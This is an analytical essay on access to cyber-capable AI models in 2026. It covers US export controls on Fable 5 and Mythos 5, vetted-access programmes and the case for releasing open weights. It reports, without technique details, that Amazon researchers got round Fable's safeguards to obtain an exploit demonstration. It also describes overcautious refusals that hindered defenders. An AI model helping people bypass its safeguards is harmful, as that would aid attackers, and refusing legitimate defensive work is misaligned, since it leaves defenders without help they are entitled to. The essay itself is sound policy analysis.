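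The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in that result. But according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, concluded that the prompts supported defensive work.

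Access came back in stages:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, while other American and foreign partners waited |

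The approval of 26 June covered "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models* puts the number of partners at more than 100 organisations and reports that legal experts and advocacy groups complained that nobody knew how the government had chosen them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

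Most defenders lost little in practice, because Anthropic's other models kept working and a team could return to Claude Opus 4.8 for those two and a half weeks. The episode is more worrying as a precedent, because the few partners Anthropic had trusted with Mythos 5 lost it on the same evening as everyone else. A team in the middle of an investigation would have had no time to move its work.

It is also unclear whether the government had the power to do this. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department this power, which suggests that it didn't already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.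 According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

The restrictions also did lasting harm to people outside the programmes. To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but, it admits, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Fable returned with the new classifier on 1 July, less than two weeks before Hugging Face needed a model to read its logs.

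### Defenders outside the United States

Foreign defenders had less access than American ones before the order and for some time after it. None of the first organisations to receive Mythos in April were from the European Union. The European Commission began negotiating with Anthropic in late May on behalf of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It confirmed only in September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026), a Portuguese news report, attributes the delay to the American restrictions and to disputes over the type and scope of access.

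An earlier report seems to contradict this. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA had been granted access, according to Techzine. Perhaps Anthropic had admitted ENISA in principle before they agreed on terms, or the June report concerned the older Mythos Preview. Either way, admission was of little use to ENISA until it could use the current model.

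Britain's position got worse during the same months. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but it didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to ECO, a British government source told the Financial Times that officials feared this was a sign of things to come. The institute evaluates models and doesn't defend networks, so this didn't cut off any British hospital or bank, but it left the government less able to warn them about what attackers might soon be able to do.

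Ordinary foreign companies now have a better chance of getting access than these examples suggest. Since October, any organisation with a suitable paid account has been able to apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic's listed requirements for that tier don't include American nationality. But the US government helps review Specialized Access, so a European grid operator that wants to test its own control systems has to tell a foreign government what it can't do with lesser access.

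Identity checks could make foreign defenders more vulnerable to another U.S. order cutting off their access. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones, so American companies also lost access to the models and had reason to protest. Techzine reports that Anthropic has since announced identity verification for certain users, partly to comply with future export rules. If Washington issued a similar order now, Anthropic might be able to cut off only foreigners, and fewer people with influence in Washington would complain.

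### What practitioners complain about

Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter against the June order that nearly 150 security leaders signed. He told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The signatories also feared that AI companies would remove useful abilities from their models to avoid the same treatment.

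Complaints about the programmes themselves come mostly from interviews, such as Chris Thompson's account of inconsistent answers and shifting limits. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", needed more powerful models without restrictions, according to teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*, which carries a Reuters report.

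This testimony shows that the problems exist but not how common they are. Reporters look for people with something to say, and testers whose applications went smoothly have little reason to contact them. The letter was about the export order, so signing it didn't mean opposing vetted access. Thompson spoke in July, before OpenAI removed the filters for Daybreak Blue and Anthropic introduced its three tiers, so some of his complaints may be out of date.

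The number of defenders who have moved to Chinese models is just as hard to estimate. Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team both switched after refusals. But Reuters also reports that models such as GLM-5.2 are becoming more popular in Silicon Valley because they cost less and nearly match American models at coding. A company that switches to save money would have done so even if Claude never refused anything.

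### How widely to open access

OpenAI and Anthropic began with different views on who should get access. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI opened its programme to vetted government bodies at every level, from federal to local. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company's tools should not go only to "the biggest fanciest companies that can afford to pay for it". Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* contrasts this with Anthropic's view that a slower rollout would help restrain the arms race with hackers.

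Each company has a point. A town council that runs a water plant can be as attractive a target as a bank, with far fewer people to defend it. But every new member has logins that a criminal could steal. Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, warns that this could make organisations with access to powerful cyber models targets. His warning also applies to Anthropic's short list, because a thief could focus on the few organisations known to have the model.

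OpenAI soon had to depart from its own principle. In late June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) attributes this to pressure from the Trump administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing the users.

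The two companies have since moved closer together. Glasswing roughly quadrupled in size in about two months, and since October individuals on a paid plan have been able to apply for Mythos. The companies still disagree mainly about whether someone working alone should get a model that writes exploits. OpenAI is willing to consider it, while Anthropic requires an organisation.

The best reply to the fourth premise is this rapid widening, along with the two-day target for Defense Access. That tier covers most of what a company's own defenders do. The premise is out of date if it rests on April's waiting lists. However, Anthropic doesn't publish how long applicants actually wait or how many it rejects.

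### Which exclusions better administration could cure

More staff could shorten the reviews. Anthropic could also raise the caps for firms with a good record, or run an emergency desk that admits intrusion victims within hours. Products that let customers prompt the model are harder to approve, because the customers might be anyone, but the company's phrase "not yet available" suggests it intends to try. Even the June order could have done less harm if the government had exempted trusted partners on the first day instead of after two weeks.

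Other honest applicants would be excluded even if the provider administered access perfectly. Suppose 1,000 people apply as individuals for a model that writes exploits, and ten of them are criminals. Requiring a public record of security work might turn away eight of the ten, along with 300 honest newcomers. Interviews and references could get some of the 300 admitted. But a careful criminal with a clean record can submit much the same application as an honest beginner with no record, so the provider has to accept some criminals or reject some beginners.

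Access to a hosted model also depends on someone else's continued consent. A contract could require the provider to give members 30 days' notice before withdrawing access. That would help in a dispute with the provider, but a government order can override a contract. Moving to a provider in another country would only change which government can give the order.

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By November, GLM-5.3 was among the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested. A defender who has downloaded it can keep using that copy without Z.ai's approval, even if Z.ai or the Chinese government later restricts access.

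## Whether defenders' needs justify releasing weights to everyone

If safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers, some evidence has to stay on site, and vetted access doesn't meet every defender's needs, then some defenders need a capable model that runs on their own machines and doesn't refuse their requests. That need doesn't by itself justify releasing the weights to everyone. When Hugging Face had to read the intruding agents' logs in July 2026, a private copy of GLM-5.2 would have worked as well as a public one.

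Unlike access through private arrangements, access to public weights requires no application and can't be withdrawn. A new two-person testing firm that a trusted-access programme turns away can therefore use them, but so can extortion gangs.

### When a release helps on balance

A release is worth making, on security grounds, if it meets this condition:

*Defence added beyond vetted access > attack added beyond models already public*

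Each side of the condition leaves out what people could do anyway. Releasing a model adds little for a security team that already has an equally good one through Daybreak, or for a criminal who already runs a similar one, such as Kimi K3. Strictly, the left side should also leave out what defenders can do with existing public models, since they can download those too.

The result depends heavily on how far the new model is ahead. The figures below are assumptions, in serious breaches per year:

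| | No better than existing open models | Well ahead, good vetted access | Well ahead, poor vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches that only the release prevents | 5 | 60 | 200 |
| Breaches that only the release causes | 2 | 150 | 150 |
| Net effect | 3 fewer | 90 more | 50 fewer |

In the first case, a developer publishes a model about as good as GLM-5.3. Attackers gain almost nothing, and a few defenders, such as a government contractor that isn't allowed to run Chinese models, gain a little. Both gains are so small that other considerations, including Saxe's worry about depending on Chinese software, could determine whether the release is justified.

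In the other two cases, the model is far better than anything public, and defenders could prevent 300 breaches a year if all of them had it. If vetted access already prevents 240 of those, releasing the weights prevents only 60 more, while allowing attackers, who had nothing like the model before, to cause another 150. If vetted access prevents only 100, the release prevents another 200, which is 50 more than it causes. The release prevents as many breaches as it causes when vetted access prevents 150, half of the 300. So the fourth premise matters a great deal for a very strong model and hardly at all for an ordinary one.

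Whether the condition is met also depends on the field. A small model that labels abusive posts gives attackers almost no help, while a model that could help someone alter a virus might enable harm that no later patch can undo.

None of these numbers is known. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but it can't recall the copies once it has published them. That is a reason to wait when the estimates are close, although defenders go without the model in the meantime.

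### Who gains more from the same tool

An attacker needs one working exploit and one system that still has the flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. A model that finds flaws speeds up the defender's search far more than it speeds up installing the repair.

Attackers were already fast before the current models existed. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available. A few flaws exploited months before a patch can pull the average below zero, so most flaws may not follow this pattern. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, Kutscher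 (2026) attributes the breaches of 2025 mostly to human and organisational failures, not directly to AI. Still, the security vendor Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious new flaws that attackers were confirmed to have used that year, up from 71 the year before.

Repairs got slower over the same period. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports on Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations. They fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

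*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the data on security flaws that Abbasi's company, Qualys, contributed to the study. A flaw found on 1,000 machines counts as 1,000 instances. After 28 days, 35% of instances were still open, and about 9%, or 47 million, had no near-term prospect of repair. Qualys sells patch-management software, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. But Abbasi also reports that organisations closed more instances than ever. They fell behind because the total had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

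Experts used to need weeks to work out a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of a program. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do it. Given 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes the code of a fix before it ships the repaired browser, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days.

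The researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without source code. It produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

These were laboratory results, and Anthropic was testing its own model. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's engine alone, and a real attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, the comparison with weaker models is directly relevant to the second case in the table. Claude Opus 4.8 managed two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones. The researchers had switched off the safeguards, so the test conditions were roughly those of an attacker running published weights.

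A rough calculation shows what this does to the people who install patches. In 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. If an organisation needs 43 days to patch and the exploit arrives on day 14, it is exposed for 29 days. If the exploit arrives on day 1, it is exposed for 42 days, about 45% longer, although its own staff were no slower. (Verizon counts the 43 days from when an organisation detects the flaw, so the real window could be longer.)

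Defenders do much better when they control the code. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own software. When a company fixes a flaw before shipping the program, that flaw never exposes anyone.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a harder time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. That is twice the share in early June, but some maintainers had asked the company in the spring to send reports more slowly.

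Outsiders have questioned these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. The security company VulnCheck found mismatches in the published counts, along with 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. Anthropic believes it misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. The exact share of flaws that have been patched is therefore doubtful, but there is still a backlog. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes bug-reporting programmes that closed because they couldn't keep up, including the one for the file-transfer tool cURL.

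A very strong model helps most where someone can change the code. Large software makers can do this, and they are also the easiest defenders to identify and vet. A hospital with the same weights on its own server still can't rewrite the software in its scanners. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that hospitals and utilities have to keep their systems running all day, so even available patches are disruptive to install. A public release therefore adds less defence than the model's abilities would suggest. The main exception is small open-source projects, which are so numerous that a vetting programme can easily miss them.

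The think tank CNAS (2025) was more optimistic. It judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, by letting them respond to attacks in real time and cover more ground. But CNAS was writing before Mythos, and it warned that this benefit might not last.

### Who argues for what

Andrew Ng makes the broadest case for openness. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mostly on who holds it. He thinks openness makes a technology safer by exposing its faults, and he suspects that some people warn about open models to get regulation that hurts their competitors. He also says open-weight models have almost caught up with the best closed ones.

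If Ng is right about the last point, another release would do little harm, as in the first case in the table. But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading models at writing exploits, so his argument doesn't extend to publishing a model like Mythos. Scale also weakens the hammer comparison, because a burglar can break one window at a time, whereas a criminal can run many copies of a model against thousands of servers.

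Cisco Talos makes the narrower demand that defenders control their own safeguards. It also complains that providers update hosted models without notice, so a task that worked last week may fail today. A team with its own copy of the weights controls the safeguards and avoids unannounced updates, but a licensed copy would be enough for this, without releasing the weights to everyone.

The AI companies' main argument for restricting access is that safeguards aren't yet good enough. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos, and repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Fable 5 needed an extra filter after Amazon's researchers got round its safeguards. That weakens confidence in safeguards, but it is also a reason to host models rather than publish their weights, because nobody could have added the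 filter to copies that people had already downloaded. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting access, since it earns its money from closed models.

In the same announcement, Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If its access programme can't admit that many defenders, the case for releasing weights to everyone becomes stronger.

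Bruce Schneier gives a different reason to worry about wide access in his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. He argues that computers have separated skill from ability, which used to go together. A doctor knows how to poison someone without a trace, and a bridge engineer knows where to put explosives to bring down a bridge. He thinks such crimes are rare because the years of training that give people the skill also give them a professional ethic. AI gives the ability to people who never had the training and don't belong to a profession.

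If he is right, releasing the weights would create new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. The argument is less persuasive for people who already have the skill, since ransomware gangs and spy agencies employ plenty of programmers whose training hasn't stopped them from taking part in attacks.

Schneier nevertheless expects safeguards to fail in the long term, because people will share open models that have none. He also sees no way to teach a model to repair software without teaching it how to break in. At least for writing exploits, he exaggerates when he calls small open models just as good as the leading ones, but his prediction requires only that they keep improving.

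Others share his doubts about how long restrictions can last. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that controlled access and limits on distributing models may buy time but are unlikely to last. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, by most assessments, China already has comparable models or will have them within about a year.

### Defenders first, everyone later

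If restrictions only delay the spread of a capability, developers can at least let defenders use that time. Researchers connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, call this "differential access", meaning that developers shape who gets a capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which is useful only if people act during the delay.

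On the earlier figures, whether a delay helps depends on how good vetted access is. Suppose public models will match the very strong model in eight months, about the lag that Ee and Kraprayoon cite. Publishing its weights now would cause 150 extra breaches a year, or 100 over the eight months. With good vetted access, publishing would prevent only 40 breaches in that time, so waiting avoids 60 on balance. After eight months, attackers could use another public model anyway, so releasing the weights would do almost no harm, as in the first case. With poor vetted access, publishing now would prevent about 133 breaches and cause 100, so the same delay would do more harm than good.

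Ee and Kraprayoon admit that restricted access delays benefits, makes developers' claims hard to check and divides defenders into those who have access and those who don't. They want governments to help decide who needs help first, turn models into tools that a water company can use, and send engineers to install them. They don't propose a date for publishing weights, but a developer could extend their argument by setting a condition for publication, such as any public model scoring within a few points of its own.

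Price is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they criticise existing programmes for concentrating on expensive models. A hospital that can't afford to run the best model gains little from being allowed to use or download it.

### Designs short of public release

Developers could also meet many defenders' needs without publishing a powerful general model. Four designs do this to different degrees:

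| Design | Does not refuse | Runs where the data is | As capable as the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed weights for vetted organisations | Yes, if the licence covers a version with few refusals | Yes | Yes, if the developer licenses its best model |
| Emergency mode for incident responders | Mostly, for a few days and for analysis only | No | Yes |
| Model shared by a sector | Yes, within the members' own rules | Partly, since data leaves the member but stays in the sector | Only with a licensed closed model |
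| Narrow defensive model, released openly | Yes, for its own task | Yes | Sometimes for that task, not in general |

**Licensed weights** come closest to satisfying all three demands and would give Talos the control it wants, but they could be stolen. If 50 organisations hold copies and each has a 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is about 40%. A leak in the third year would probably matter less, because public models would have caught up. Developers could require hardware that runs the weights without letting the customer read them, but the customer then couldn't alter the model and would depend on the developer to loosen its refusals.

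An emergency mode would address the problem Hugging Face had on its first attempt. A company would register in advance and name the people who may declare an emergency. During an intrusion, one of them would phone the provider from outside the affected network, and the provider would lift its filters for perhaps 72 hours so that the team could decode malware and read logs. Without the phone call, an intruder with a stolen login might declare the emergency. The provider could still block requests for new exploits, so anyone who declared a false emergency would gain little. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer such a mode, although it seems easy to try. An emergency mode wouldn't help a team whose logs contain secrets it isn't allowed to send to anyone.

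Talos proposes that a sector share a model, which could reduce the risk of theft if the sector held licensed weights. If the 50 organisations formed five groups with one copy each, the yearly chance of a leak would fall to about 5%, assuming each group guarded its copy as well as a single member would. But a thief would have more reason to attack a server that a whole industry uses, and a bank's lawyers might object to sending evidence to a machine that its competitors help to run.

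Narrow models, such as those OpenAI published for labelling abusive text, are the easiest to release safely. Ee and Kraprayoon list several security tasks that favour defenders, including tracking which machines a company owns, sorting alerts and writing patches. A model that picks out a hospital's outdated machines is very useful to the hospital but of little use to an attacker outside its network.

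Releasing a patching model to everyone is harder to justify than releasing the inventory and alert tools, because repairing a flaw requires analyzing it, and someone could use that analysis to attack systems that haven't installed the repair. A developer might therefore publish those tools at once but withhold a strong patching model from the public until vetted users had fixed the most serious flaws in their backlog.
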